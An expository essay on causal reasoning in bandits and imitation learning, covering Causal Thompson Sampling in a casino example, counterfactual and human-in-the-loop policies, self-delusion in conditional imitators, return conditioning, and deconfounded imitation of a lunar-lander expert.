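*Structural Causal Bandits* (Lee and Bareinboim, 2018) gives an extreme case in which not intervening is best. A variable $X$ always takes the opposite value to a hidden fair coin, and the learner gets a reward whenever the two differ. The learner therefore gets the reward every time if it leaves $X$ alone, but only half the time if it sets $X$ to either value. It doesn't need to observe what $X$ would have been, as long as "do nothing" is one of its options.

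### Causal Thompson Sampling

A player who starts without the four averages has to learn them while trying not to lose too much. Thompson Sampling is a standard method for this. For each machine, the player keeps a probability distribution over the unknown payout rate, and this distribution narrows as wins and losses accumulate. In each round, the player draws one random value from each distribution and plays the machine with the highest draw. The player therefore tries machines that might be good and stops playing those that are clearly bad.

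Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl adapt the method to intentions:

1. Before play starts, take the payout rates of gamblers observed on the floor and enter them as the estimates for following one's inclination, for each intended machine.
2. At the start of a round, register the intended machine $x$.
3. Look up the current estimates for playing $x$ and for playing the other machine, given that $x$ was intended.
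4. Give the machine with the higher estimate a weight of 1 and the other a weight of 1 minus the gap between the estimates.
5. Draw a random payout rate for each machine from its distribution for intention $x$, multiply it by the weight, and play the machine with the larger product.
6. Record the win or loss under that combination of intended and played machine only.

Once the estimates are close to 15% and 45%, the gap is 0.30, so the player multiplies every draw for the intended machine by 0.70. This weighting makes the player commit sooner to the machine that seems better. That helps if the early estimates are right, but could slow recovery if they're wrong.

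The simulations compared three players over 1,000 rounds, repeated 1,000 times. One used ordinary Thompson Sampling and ignored which machine it intended to play. Another kept separate records for each intended machine but started with no estimates and used no weights. The third used the full causal version. The simulations measured regret against a player who could see $D$ and $B$ and always picked the better machine.

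Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl also report a scenario named Paradoxical Switching, which has the same rule for inclinations as the casino but different payouts. Gamblers who follow their inclination win 40% of the time on M1 and 15% on M2, so M1 looks far better in the records. Under random assignment, gamblers win 35% of the time on M1 and 37.5% on M2. The naive learner therefore chooses M1, while the causal learner chooses M2 and does better. The best plan is again to switch every time, because people drawn to M1 win 60% of the time on M2, and people drawn to M2 win 30% of the time on M1.

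| | Casino | Paradoxical Switching |
|---|---|---|
| Gamblers following their inclination win | 15% | 27.5% |
| Naive learner wins | 30% (no preference) | 35% (plays M1) |
| Causal learner wins | 30% (no preference) | 37.5% (plays M2) |
| Player using the regret decision criterion wins | 45% | 45% |
| Regret of ordinary Thompson Sampling | 150.47 | 83.56 |
| Regret with separate records per intention | 11.03 | 13.39 |
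| Regret of Causal Thompson Sampling | 0.94 | 4.71 |

The first regret figure follows from the payout rates. A player who wins 30% of the time instead of 45% falls behind by 150 wins every 1,000 rounds. In the casino, a wrong choice loses the player 0.30 wins on average, so a regret of 11 corresponds to about 37 wrong choices in 1,000 rounds, and a regret of 0.94 to about three.

### Is this just a contextual bandit?

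In a contextual bandit, the learner sees some information about each case before acting and learns which action suits which context. For example, a website might choose an advert according to the visitor's country. A reviewer for NIPS, the conference that published the 2015 paper, objected that an intention the player can observe looks like one more piece of context, and that methods for contextual bandits had existed for years. The reviewer also complained that the player with separate records, which is a contextual bandit, had not received the observational data that the causal version started with.

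In their published reply, Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl largely conceded the first point. They agreed that a contextual bandit algorithm can solve the problem by treating intention as context, and called this the essence of their proposal. They defended the paper on the grounds that bandit research had not previously distinguished the action a player intends from the action it carries out, and that this distinction lets a player use easily obtained observational records to get started. They also noted that with two actions, a player can estimate the payout rates without recording intentions, as the algebra above illustrates.

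The simulations support the reviewer on how much conditioning on intention contributes. Adding the intention as a context removes about 93% of the regret in the casino and 84% in Paradoxical Switching. The causal version removes most of the remaining regret, but it differs from the contextual player in both its starting estimates and its weights, so these results don't show how much each contributes.

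Causal reasoning can fill in context missing from the observational records, which an ordinary contextual bandit algorithm would not do. Suppose a record shows that a gambler played M1 and lost, but leaves the context blank. Because nobody interfered, the gambler must have intended to play M1, so the record belongs with the results for intending M1 and playing M1. A contextual algorithm cannot make this inference unless somebody specifies that the context is the action people would have taken.

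The 2015 paper also argues that adjusting for an agent's own inclination is always safe, whereas adjusting for some other variables is not, and that deciding which ones are safe requires knowledge of how the data arose. This is a good reason for care with observational records, but it matters less when the learner sets the action itself, since it can then condition on anything fixed beforehand without biasing its estimates. Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee add that an intention, unlike an ordinary context, normally turns into the action. A website can still record a user's country after picking an advert, but a standard bandit algorithm either never lets the intention form or overwrites it, so somebody has to change how the agent acts before the intention can be recorded.

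The casino example is also consistent with Schulte and Poupart's argument that learning by direct interaction is already causal. Ordinary Thompson Sampling correctly estimates the average effect of each machine, and once the gambler's intention is among its inputs, it also correctly estimates the effects for each intention. But the example shows that knowing the average effect of every action is not always enough to act as well as possible.

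Another NIPS reviewer suggested an even simpler solution, which is to relabel the two arms as "follow my inclination" and "go against it" and run an ordinary bandit algorithm. This works in both scenarios because going against the inclination is always right in them. It would fail if one machine were better for everybody, since each relabelled arm would then lead to the better machine only some of the time. Keeping all four averages works in either situation.

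### Four machines and three kinds of data

With more than two machines, a gambler who goes against their inclination has several machines to choose from. Forney, Pearl and Bareinboim (2017), in *Counterfactual Data-Fusion for Online Reinforcement Learners*, extend the casino to four machines, numbered 0 to 3. Sober gamblers go for machine 0 when the lights are off and machine 1 when they blink, while drunk gamblers go for machine 2 when the lights are off and machine 3 when they blink. Whichever machine a gambler intends to play pays out 20% of the time. The next machine pays out 60% of the time, the one after that 50%, and the remaining one 30%, with machine 0 following machine 3. The four machines are again tied both in the records, at 20%, and under random assignment, at 40%. The best strategy is to play the machine after the intended one.

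The player now has 16 averages to learn. Watching other gamblers supplies the four in which the intended and played machines match. A randomised study like the inspectors' supplies the overall rate for each machine, which constrains the rest, because

$$E[Y_a] = \sum_x P(\text{intended } x)\, E[\,Y_a \mid \text{intended } x\,].$$

With four machines, each of these equations has three unknowns, so the records and the study can't determine the payout rates on their own, as they did with two machines. They can still help the player learn faster. Suppose the player has learned that machine 1 pays 30% to people drawn to machine 2 and 50% to people drawn to machine 3. The records show that it pays 20% to people drawn to machine 1, and the study shows that it pays 40% overall. All four intentions are equally common, so the four rates must add up to 160%. That leaves 60% for people drawn to machine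 0, so the player learns that machine 1 is the best choice for that intention without having to try it.

Forney, Pearl and Bareinboim combine this calculation with the player's own results, giving more weight to estimates with less variance. They also add a formula for inferring how one machine pays gamblers with a given intention from how another machine pays them. If all the quantities are exact, this formula reduces to the previous one, because the other machine contributes only the share of gamblers with that intention. It therefore adds little independent information when the records already show that share.

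In simulations of 3,000 rounds, the combined method had an average regret of 42.23 in the four-machine casino, compared with 65.04 for the 2015 approach, which uses the observational records but not the randomised study. In a four-machine version of Paradoxical Switching, the machine with the highest rate under random assignment was the best choice only for people already drawn to it. The combined method's regret there was 36.91, compared with 64.70 for the 2015 approach.

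### Keeping a person in the loop

Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee turn the idea into a general theory. They rename the rule the counterfactual decision criterion and define a counterfactual policy as one that takes the intended action as an input and returns the action to carry out. In problems with many steps, the policy also takes the current state. They prove that the best counterfactual policy is never worse than the best policy that ignores intentions, since a counterfactual policy can always disregard the intended action. The two are equally good if no hidden confounder links the intended action to what follows.

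Using intentions as an extra input can slow learning when they turn out to be irrelevant. Their bandit algorithm runs a separate learner for each intended action, so each learner gets only a share of the data. With $K$ actions and $T$ rounds, the algorithm's guaranteed limit on regret is proportional to $K\sqrt{T \log T}$, compared with the usual $\sqrt{KT \log T}$ for a learner that ignores intentions. With four machines, the guarantee is therefore twice as loose. But if intentions do matter, a learner that ignores them can lose a fixed amount in every round, as in the casino, however much data it collects.

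The shop from the first section is a sequential example of the theory. The best counterfactual policy is to ask the manager each day whether to restock and then do the opposite. This earns 0.9 a day on average and has a value of 9, compared with 8.2 for the best rule based on the shelves alone. The manager's decisions are terrible, but they reveal the unrecorded operating error because they depend on it.

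Zhang and Bareinboim (2022), in *Can Humans Be out of the Loop?*, concluded that a machine can do worse by ignoring human advice, even when the human's decisions are less accurate than its own. In the casino, the gambler alone wins 15% of the time and the machine alone 30%, but a machine that consults the gambler wins 45%. Full automation loses the information in the person's inclination.

Asking somebody at every step may be impractical, so Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee consider limiting how often a policy can ask. A hybrid policy first decides, from the current state, whether to ask for the person's intended action, and may ask for at most a fraction $\delta$ of the total running time. Their example is a self-driving car that may consult its driver for no more than 10% of the journey. In the shop, asking adds 0.08 a day in every state of the shelves, so the value rises steadily with the limit,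 from 8.2 with no questions to 8.28 at 10%, 8.6 at 50% and 9 when the policy can always ask. In problems where the manager's inclination is more informative in some states than in others, a good hybrid policy would reserve its questions for those states. The best hybrid policy is harder to compute than the best policy without a limit, because the constraints are no longer linear.

### What the inclination has to carry

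For this approach to work, the agent must notice its inclination before acting, but the agent doesn't need to know what caused it. The gambler only has to notice "I was about to play M1", even without realising that the lights influenced that intention. *A Framework for Empirical Counterfactuals, or For All Intents, a Purpose*, a dissertation from the University of California, Los Angeles, reports support for the approach from both simulations and experiments with human subjects.

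People change their minds while deliberating, which makes it less obvious which choice to record as their intention. Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee use the last choice before the interruption, however often the person wavered beforehand. A counterfactual can also be well defined in theory even when no experiment can produce it. Park and Lee (2026), in *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making*, therefore require an explicit statement of the learner's experimental capabilities, and let the learner choose only among counterfactual actions that those capabilities support.

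Using other people's records also requires that the player's inclinations arise in the same way as theirs. A player who is indifferent to blinking lights can't assume the 15% applies to them, and should learn the averages from their own play.

The inclination must also still carry the hidden information. If the player lets a coin decide which machine to "intend", both machines pay 30% whichever way the coin lands. Using the inclination of a program that chooses from fully recorded inputs doesn't help either, because the learner already has those inputs.

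A gambler's stated intention can become a less useful guide to the better machine once the gambler learns to distrust first impulses. Suppose such a gambler feels drawn to M1 and so decides to play M2. An adviser who still recommends the opposite of the stated intention sends the gambler back to M1, and the winning rate falls from 45% to 15%. A learner that keeps updating its averages would eventually switch to recommending the stated machine. But if the gambler reverses the first impulse at random half the time and reports only the result, the stated intention is unrelated to drink or lights, and the best winning rate anyone can achieve by using it is 30%.

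## A five-armed bandit in which the imitator mistakes its own choices for evidence

In the casino, a gambler's inclination was informative because drink and lights had helped to cause it. An imitator's choices have no such cause, so they provide no evidence about what the expert knew. In *Shaking the foundations*, Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) show what happens when an imitator treats them as evidence anyway.

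Their smallest example has two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog, with both arrangements equally likely. Somebody tells the expert where the prize is, and the expert always opens that box. The records show which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not what the expert was told. A learner fits a model to the records and then plays the game itself, opening whichever box the model predicts the expert would open. The expert opened each box half the time, so the learner picks one at random, say box 1.

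Let $\theta$ be the box that holds the prize and $a$ the box the learner opens. If the learner conditions on its choice in the ordinary way, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\theta{=}1 \mid a{=}1) = \frac{\tfrac12 \times 1}{\tfrac12 \times 1 + \tfrac12 \times 0} = 1, \qquad P(\text{prize} \mid a{=}1) = 1.$$

The learner is now certain that it will find the prize, and it would have been just as certain about box 2. The inference is sound for the records, because the expert opened box 1 only when the prize was there. But this time a random choice opened the box. Treating that choice as an intervention removes the expert's factor and leaves the original belief unchanged:

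$$P(\theta{=}1 \mid do(a{=}1)) = \tfrac12, \qquad P(\text{prize} \mid do(a{=}1)) = \tfrac12 \times 1 + \tfrac12 \times 0 = \tfrac12.$$

Ortega and colleagues call the first result a self-delusion. To avoid it, the learner needs a correct model of what causes what. If a hidden mechanism moved the prize into whichever box somebody opened, the records would look the same, but the learner's certainty would be justified.

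The delusion does no harm in this game, because the learner opens only one box and has to guess anyway. It matters when the learner has to use what it found to choose again. A conditional imitator that found the frog in this game could not update its beliefs, because its model gave that outcome a probability of zero and Bayes' rule would require dividing zero by zero. A noisier game with more rounds shows how the error develops.

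### One losing pull

The second example is a bandit with five arms. The best arm, $\theta$, pays out 75% of the time, and each of the others pays out 25% of the time. Each arm is equally likely to be $\theta$, which stays the same throughout the game. The expert knows $\theta$ but pulls it with probability only 0.6, and pulls each of the other arms with probability 0.1. The imitator knows all of this except which arm is $\theta$.

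After the imitator pulls arm $a$ and sees payout $o$, it can update its beliefs in two ways:

$$\text{conditional:}\quad P(\theta \mid a, o) \propto P(\theta)\,P(a \mid \theta)\,P(o \mid \theta, a)$$

$$\text{interventional:}\quad P(\theta \mid do(a), o) \propto P(\theta)\,P(o \mid \theta, a)$$

(The sign $\propto$ means "proportional to", so dividing the five results by their total gives probabilities.) The only difference is the factor $P(a \mid \theta)$, the probability that the expert would have pulled this arm.

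Suppose the imitator pulls arm 3 and loses. Under the conditional policy, the weight for arm 3 being the best is 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.15, and the weight for each other arm is 0.1 × 0.75 = 0.075. Arm 3 therefore has a probability of 0.15/0.45, or a third, of being the best. Without the expert's factor (the 0.6 or 0.1), the weights are 0.25 for arm 3 and 0.75 for each other arm, so the probability for arm 3 is 0.25/3.25, or about 8%. The imitator then acts as the expert would, averaged over these beliefs, so it pulls arm 3 with probability 0.1 plus half its belief that arm 3 is the best.

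| | Conditional policy | Interventional policy |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in arm 3 before the pull | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Belief after a loss | 0.33 | 0.08 |
| Chance of pulling arm 3 again after a loss | 0.27 | 0.14 |
| Belief after a win | 0.82 | 0.43 |
| Chance of pulling arm 3 again after a win | 0.51 | 0.31 |

The conditional imitator becomes more confident that arm 3 is the best each time it pulls it, whether it wins or loses. The expert is six times as likely to pull the best arm as any other given arm, so the conditional imitator multiplies the odds of arm 3 against each other arm by six when it pulls arm 3 itself. A loss then divides those odds by three, so they still double. After five losses in a row on arm 3, the conditional imitator would be 89% sure that arm 3 was the best, while the interventional imitator's belief would be about 0.1%.

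If the expert had made that first losing pull, a belief of one third would have been correct. The conditional policy predicts the expert's actions as well as any policy can, so an engineer who tested it on new recordings of the expert would find nothing wrong.

### Twenty rounds and a hundred

Ortega and colleagues show three simulated runs of 20 rounds for each policy, with the best arm labelled 1. The first conditional imitator pulled arm 3 in 19 of the 20 rounds. The second settled on arm 1, and the third pulled arm 2 14 times. The three interventional imitators pulled arm 1 in nine, eight and eight of their last ten rounds, although one of them had not tried it in the first ten.

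These runs are more repetitive than they should be. An imitator that averages over what the expert would do never pulls any arm with a probability above 0.6, so the chance of the first run ending with eighteen straight pulls of arm 3 was at most about one in ten thousand. The simulation probably used a less noisy policy than the one in the formulas.

The formulas still imply that the conditional imitator can lock onto a wrong arm. Once it is nearly certain of one, it pulls that arm 60% of the time and the best arm 10% of the time. On geometric average, each pull of the wrong arm multiplies that arm's odds against the best arm by about 3.5, and each pull of the best arm divides them by about 10. At those pull rates, the odds grow by about two thirds per round. A locked-on imitator wins 30% of the time, while the expert wins 55% and random pulling wins 35%.

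In *Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference* (2022), Vuorio, de Haan and colleagues ran the same bandit in games of a hundred rounds. They trained a neural network with a memory to predict the expert's next pull and averaged the results over ten training runs. The network closely matched the conditional policy, both on the expert's recorded games and in its own games, where it did much worse than the expert. The exact interventional policy approached the expert's behaviour.

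A better network or more recordings would not have helped, since both bring the learner closer to the conditional policy. The problem differs from a more familiar one in imitation learning, where small mistakes lead the imitator into situations the expert never recorded. Ortega and colleagues point out that an imitator that predicted the expert perfectly would have little trouble with unfamiliar situations but would still delude itself by treating its own choices as evidence.

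### The link to Thompson sampling

The interventional policy can run without computing any averages. In each round, the imitator does three things:

1. It draws one arm at random according to its current beliefs about which is the best.
2. It acts as the expert would if that arm were the best.
3. It updates its beliefs on the payout alone.

This is nearly the Thompson Sampling used in the casino. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (2017) defines the general method as drawing one possible version of the world from the current beliefs and taking the action with the highest expected reward in that version. The interventional imitator instead takes the action the expert would take in that version. If the expert always pulls the best arm, the two methods are identical. With the erratic expert, the imitator learns which arm is best but still pulls it only 60% of the time, so its winning rate rises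 to 55% instead of 75%.

Ortega and Braun (2013), in *Generalized Thompson sampling for sequential decision-making and causal inference*, trace Thompson sampling to a 1933 paper in which Thompson considered how to test two drugs while giving as few patients as possible the worse one. He suggested giving each drug to a share of patients equal to the current probability that it was better. Ortega and Braun derive this method from probability theory, adding only that an agent's past actions count as interventions, whereas people usually defend it as a rule of thumb that works well.

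*A Bayesian Rule for Adaptive Control based on Causal Interventions* (Ortega and Braun, 2009) had earlier explained this addition with a story about a statistician who fits a model to some data and uses it to generate simulated data. She would never feed the simulated data back into the model as new observations, because they only reflect what the model already contains. But if somebody gives the simulated data to the original source and the source responds, she should learn from the response, and to interpret it she needs to know what the source received. Similarly, an imitator's past actions help it to interpret the payouts, but they are not evidence by themselves.

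Most work on reinforcement learning avoids the delusion without mentioning causality. Its models describe how the world responds to each action and assign no probability to the action itself, so they have no factor $P(a \mid \theta)$ to include by mistake. The factor appears when a model learns to predict actions and outcomes together as one sequence, as a language model does with text.

Ortega and Braun (2008), in *A Minimum Relative Entropy Principle for Learning and Acting*, prove that the interventional policy converges to the expert's under two conditions. The first is a stability requirement on how evidence accumulates. The second is that any two hypotheses about the world that make the same predictions for as long as the learner follows the correct expert must also imply the same actions. Otherwise the learner might never gather the evidence to choose between them.

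The policy can converge without learning as fast as possible. Ortega and Braun simulated 1,000 ten-armed bandits for 1,000 rounds each and compared their method with Gittins indices, a computation-heavy method that plans exploration in advance. The two methods eventually performed about equally well, but the Gittins player earned considerably more in the early rounds.

Researchers have also asked whether trained networks learn this kind of sampling. *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2023) trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the best action from a record of earlier actions and rewards. It presented the result as a form of posterior sampling, which means drawing a belief and acting on it. Chen, Du and colleagues (2026) tested this on several kinds of bandit in *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning A Posterior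 Sampler?*. A true posterior sampler would choose with the same probabilities if the earlier pulls were shuffled. Its later action probabilities, averaged over the futures it predicts, would also equal its present ones. The trained networks consistently failed both tests, even where their rewards closely tracked those of Thompson Sampling. Good performance in a bandit is therefore weak evidence about how a network updates its beliefs.

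### When the two policies agree

How far the two policies diverge depends on how much the expert's actions reveal about $\theta$ compared with the payouts. In the five-armed bandit, an action changes the odds by a factor of six and a payout by a factor of three, so the action outweighs the payout. If the best arm paid out 90% of the time and the others 10%, a payout would change the odds by a factor of nine, and a loss would count against the chosen arm even for a conditional imitator. An imitator nearly certain of a wrong arm would then lose confidence over time. By the same calculation, with this expert, lock-in stops sustaining itself once the best arm pays out about 86% of the time and the others 14%.

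Vuorio and colleagues varied how noisy the expert and the payouts were. The expert ranged from always pulling the best arm to pulling at random, and the best arm's payout rate ranged from 100% to 50%. The interventional policy performed about as well as the expert across the whole range, but the conditional policy did so only where the expert was noisier than the payouts.

The conditional imitator does worst when the expert is reliable but the payouts are noisy. If the expert always pulls the best arm, the imitator becomes certain after its own first pull that it has found that arm, and repeats the pull forever. It is right in one game out of five. If the best arm pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%, the imitator wins 35% of the time on average, the same as pulling at random, while the expert wins 75% of the time. If the expert pulls at random, its choices reveal nothing about $\theta$,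 so the conditional and interventional policies are identical, but the expert's behaviour is then not worth copying.

In many practical tasks, the observations are rich enough to identify the task almost immediately. Once the imitator knows $\theta$, its own action adds no information, and conditioning and intervening give the same predictions, as the survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) also notes. Ortega and colleagues expect the delusion to be negligible in such cases. Vuorio and colleagues describe a less favourable kind of task, where the hidden variable always affects what the expert does but affects the surroundings only in certain places. Until the imitator reaches one of those places, its own behaviour is the only apparent evidence it has.

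### Conditioning on success

An imitator can also copy only what the demonstrator did in the cases that ended well. Engineers call this goal conditioning, or return conditioning if the goal is a total reward (the return). Ortega and colleagues object that a learner's choice of goal is itself an action. If the learner conditions on that goal as if it were an observation, it draws false conclusions about the hidden variable.

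In the drug example from the first section, a quarter of all patients are resistant to the disease, but 54% of the survivors are. Suppose an imitator that cannot see hypertension copies the treatments that survivors received. It gives the drug to 49% of patients, and 33% of all patients survive. If it had ignored the outcomes and given the drug as often as the physicians did, to 29% of patients, 36% would have survived. Aiming for survival lowers the survival rate here because the imitator treats patients as if more than half of them were resistant, even though its choice of goal has no effect on who is resistant.

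The same method works if the records include hypertension. Copying the survivors' treatments separately for patients with and without hypertension raises survival from the physicians' 44.2% to 46.5%, close to the best possible 47.1%. This agrees with a theorem in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) that imitating the successes never lowers the success rate if the recorded state contains everything the demonstrator used to choose.

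However, the improvement can be tiny. Russo considers two arms that succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time and a demonstrator who pulls each equally often. Among the successes, 50.5% came from the better arm, so the imitator pulls it 50.5% of the time. Its success rate rises only from 50% to 50.005%, although it could have used the same records to identify the better arm and pull it every time.

Luck can mislead an imitator even without a hidden confounder. *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) describes a choice between two gambles and a safe action that always pays 1. One of the gambles pays 1 half the time but averages −2.5. If the demonstrator chose all three actions equally often, a third of the recorded rewards of exactly 1 came from that gamble and two thirds from the safe action. An imitator that aims for a reward of 1 chooses between the two in these proportions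 and earns −0.17 on average, because its target doesn't account for how much the gamble loses when it fails. It still reaches that target more often than the demonstrator did, 83% of the time instead of 50%, so the example doesn't contradict Russo's theorem.

Paster and colleagues' remedy is to sort the recorded episodes into groups that don't depend on how chance events turned out, then condition on a group's average return. In the gambling example, a group might contain all the episodes with the same action. Their method earned the full 1, while ordinary return conditioning earned about zero at best. *Dichotomy of Control* (2022) likewise separates what an agent can control from what it cannot.

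*Incoherence in Goal-Conditioned Autoregressive Models* (Karwowski and Douglas, 2025) identifies another weakness of goal conditioning, which requires neither luck nor a hidden variable. A runner chooses between a forest path, which leads to success with probability 3/4, and a ridge, where the correct turn guarantees success and the wrong one guarantees failure. The recorded runners turned at random, so they succeeded on the ridge half the time. An imitator conditioned on success therefore takes the forest path 60% of the time, even though it would always turn correctly on the ridge. Its choice of path reflects the recorded runners' random turns instead of the turns it would make itself, and retraining it on its own runs reduces this error.

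### How this differs from misjudging the arms

In a footnote, Ortega and colleagues call self-delusions "unrelated to the problem arising from observational confounding". The works they cite there concern learners that pick up misleading patterns from their training data. The naive learner at the door makes this kind of error when it misjudges the effects of actions, since it does so while studying the records.

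The bandit separates the two errors. In the expert's records, every arm wins 55% of the time, because the expert usually pulls an arm when it is the best. If the learner sets the arm without knowing $\theta$, every arm wins 35% of the time. A naive learner therefore overrates all five arms by the same amount, so this error doesn't lead it to prefer a wrong one. The conditional imitator has the correct win rate for each arm at every value of $\theta$, and goes wrong only when it treats its own pulls as evidence about $\theta$. In the door example, however, the naive learner chooses the wrong button on its first press, before it has any actions of its own to mistake for evidence.

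The two errors are still related. Both come from a hidden variable that guided the demonstrator, and both involve applying the factor $P(a \mid \theta)$ to an action that the hidden variable did not influence. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (2024) discusses them together and recommends training first on recorded behaviour and then, for a shorter time, on data without the confounding.

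The two errors respond differently to experience, though. A naive learner at the door can correct its estimates by pressing the buttons itself and counting the outcomes, whereas a conditional imitator at the bandit can play a thousand rounds and only grow more certain of the wrong arm, unless someone changes how it learns. Training an imitator to update on payouts alone is harder than writing down that rule, because the expert's records never state $\theta$.

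## A lunar lander with unknown controls: recovering the expert's policy

An imitator in the five-armed bandit can update on payouts alone only if it knows how often each arm pays out for each value of $\theta$. In most tasks these probabilities aren't known in advance, so the imitator must learn them from data. In *Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, Vuorio, Brehmer and colleagues (2022) ask which data are enough. The revised version, *Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference*, adds tests on simulated vehicles and robots, including a lunar lander.

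LunarLander is a standard test program in which a small craft descends towards a landing pad. At each step the pilot does nothing or fires the main, left or right engine. In the modified version, a setting known only to the expert determines whether the keys for the left and right engines are swapped. The setting stays the same for the whole flight. On 15% of steps, the simulator replaces the pilot's choice with a random action.

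If the random action is equally likely to be any of the four, a side key fires its own engine 88.75% of the time and the opposite engine 3.75% of the time. One press is therefore strong evidence about the keys, provided the craft's movement shows which engine fired. An expert's key presses can be even stronger evidence. To use invented percentages, when the craft tilts, the expert might press the key that corrects the tilt 98% of the time and the opposite key 2% of the time. An imitator that thinks both settings equally likely presses the left key, the right engine fires, and the tilt gets worse.

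The movement is about 24 times as likely with swapped keys as with normal ones (0.8875 against 0.0375). The interventional policy uses only this evidence, so it presses the right key next with a probability of 94%. The conditional policy also treats its own press as evidence, and an expert would have made that press 49 times as often with normal keys as with swapped ones. Together, these give odds of about 2 to 1 that the keys are normal, so the conditional policy presses the wrong key again with a probability of two thirds.

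### Demonstrations that leave the policy open

The interventional policy is not identifiable from demonstrations in general. To see why, take away the simulator's random actions, make the expert perfect, and look only at what happens when the craft tilts to one particular side. There are two possible worlds:

- In the swapped-key world, the keys are swapped on half the flights, and the expert always presses the one that levels the craft.
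- In the habit world, either key levels the craft, and the expert happens to favour the left key on half the flights and the right key on the others.

The records are the same in both worlds. On any given flight, the expert uses only one key for this tilt, and it always works. Suppose the imitator presses left and the craft levels. In the swapped-key world, the imitator has learned the setting, so the interventional policy presses left next time too. In the habit world, the imitator still doesn't know which key the expert would have favoured, so the interventional policy picks either key with equal probability. No amount of such data can determine which policy is correct. The records also don't show what to do after a failed press, because the expert's presses never fail.

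Venkatesh and Malikopoulos reach a similar conclusion for problems in which a hidden context may influence every choice the expert makes. Records that omit the context are enough to work out how the state evolves on average under the expert, but not how it evolves in each context or what full rule the expert uses to choose actions.

### When each flight reveals its own setting

Vuorio and colleagues prove that demonstrations alone are enough under two conditions. The hidden variable must stay fixed within each trajectory (one continuous record of states and actions, such as a flight). Each trajectory must also be recurrent, meaning it contains every combination of state and action infinitely often.

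The proof relies on the fact that something constant cannot create a correlation. Across many flights, the setting affects both which key the expert presses and how the craft moves. Within one flight it never changes, so any connection between key and movement must be the effect of the key. The argument has three steps:

1. Take a single trajectory and count how often each next state follows each state and action. Because every combination recurs forever, these frequencies converge to the true dynamics for that trajectory's hidden value, $P(s' \mid s, a, \theta)$. Counting how often the expert takes each action in each state gives the expert's policy for the same value, $\pi_{\text{exp}}(a \mid s, \theta)$.
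2. Repeat this for many trajectories. Each one yields a pair, consisting of one set of dynamics and one expert policy. The share of trajectories that yield each pair shows how common it is, which supplies $P(\theta)$. The learner does not need to know what $\theta$ stands for.
3. Combine the parts into the interventional policy. After the history $h_t = (s_0, a_0, \dots, s_t)$, this policy is

$$\pi_{\text{int}}(a \mid h_t) = \sum_\theta w_t(\theta)\,\pi_{\text{exp}}(a \mid s_t, \theta), \qquad w_t(\theta) \propto P(\theta)\prod_{i<t} P(s_{i+1} \mid s_i, a_i, \theta).$$

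If the expert sometimes pressed the other key during each flight, an observer could tell the two worlds apart, because that press would fail in the swapped-key world and work in the habit world.

The five-armed bandit meets the conditions if its games go on forever, because the expert pulls even the worst arms a tenth of the time. The door with the coloured light does not meet them, because the colour can change before every press, so each trajectory is one press long.

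These are strong assumptions. No real record is infinite, and a lander does not repeat its descent after touching down. The proof also covers only countable sets of states and actions, whereas a craft's position and speed vary continuously and may never take the same values twice. The expert's choice must depend only on the current state and the hidden variable, which excludes a pilot who gets tired or learns during the flight. Good experts also make recurrence less likely because they avoid bad states and actions. Vuorio and colleagues expect the approach to work in practice when demonstrations are long and both the expert and the environment are noisy enough to cover most situations.

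An imitator that has identified the interventional policy may still never act like the expert. It can do so only if the consequences of its own actions eventually reveal the hidden value, and if the expert's policy depends only on the dynamics, as it would if every expert pursued the same goal. If the hidden variable were instead the expert's intended landing site, and nothing the imitator observed depended on it, the imitator could never learn the site by flying the craft.

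### Replacing assumptions with data

The first version of the paper describes three situations in which the interventional policy is identifiable. They differ in how much the learner can do besides studying old records.

| What the learner has | What must hold |
|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | Every demonstration is recurrent |
| Demonstrations and its own exploration | The exploration is recurrent, and the state changes in each demonstration reveal its hidden value |
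| An expert who answers questions while the learner acts | The expert knows the hidden value |

If the learner can explore, it can try bad actions itself, so the expert doesn't have to. But the expert's flights must still contain clues to the setting. An expert who kept the craft so level that it never needed the side engines would not show how the keys were wired. The learner would then have to ask the expert, as it would if the expert or the environment had a memory that the recorded state left out.

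In all three situations, the expert can see the hidden variable. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026), a thesis, also covers variables that neither the expert nor the imitator can see. It uses the earlier part of each trajectory to remove the false correlations these variables cause.

### Learning the setting from the learner's own flights

The practical algorithm is for a learner that has demonstrations and can explore. It trains three neural networks. An inference network reads a flight so far and outputs a belief about a hidden label $\hat\theta$, a dynamics network predicts the next state from the current state, the action and the label, and a policy network chooses actions given the state and the label. Training repeats four steps:

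1. The learner flies the lander with a policy that has no access to the true setting. It can press keys at random, or follow its current policy with a guessed label.
2. It trains the inference and dynamics networks on these flights.
3. It runs the inference network on each of the expert's flights and attaches the resulting label.
4. It trains the policy network to predict the expert's action from the state and the label. Copying an expert by supervised prediction in this way is called behavioural cloning.

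In step 2, training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\hat\theta \sim q(\hat\theta \mid h_t)}\big[\log p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t, \hat\theta)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(\hat\theta \mid h_t)\,\|\,p(\hat\theta)\big),$$

where $q$ is the inference network's belief and $p(\hat\theta)$ is a fixed starting belief. The first term rewards accurate predictions of the next state. The second, weighted by $\beta$, penalises beliefs that stray from the starting belief without improving the predictions enough to justify it. This is a form of variational inference, which replaces an exact calculation of beliefs with a trained approximation.

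The networks have to learn from exploration because of what actions reveal in each kind of data. For any complete flight, the correct belief about the setting is

$$P(\theta \mid h_t) \propto P(\theta)\prod_{i<t} P(a_i \mid h_i, \theta)\,P(s_{i+1} \mid s_i, a_i, \theta).$$

On the expert's flights, the factor $P(a_i \mid h_i, \theta)$ differs between settings, so a network trained on them learns to treat the choice of keys as evidence about $\theta$. On the learner's flights, the pilot doesn't know $\theta$, so this factor is the same for every setting and cancels when the probabilities are scaled to add up to one. This leaves the weight $w_t(\theta)$ in the interventional policy. A network trained on the learner's flights therefore learns to infer $\theta$ only from the effects of each key press.

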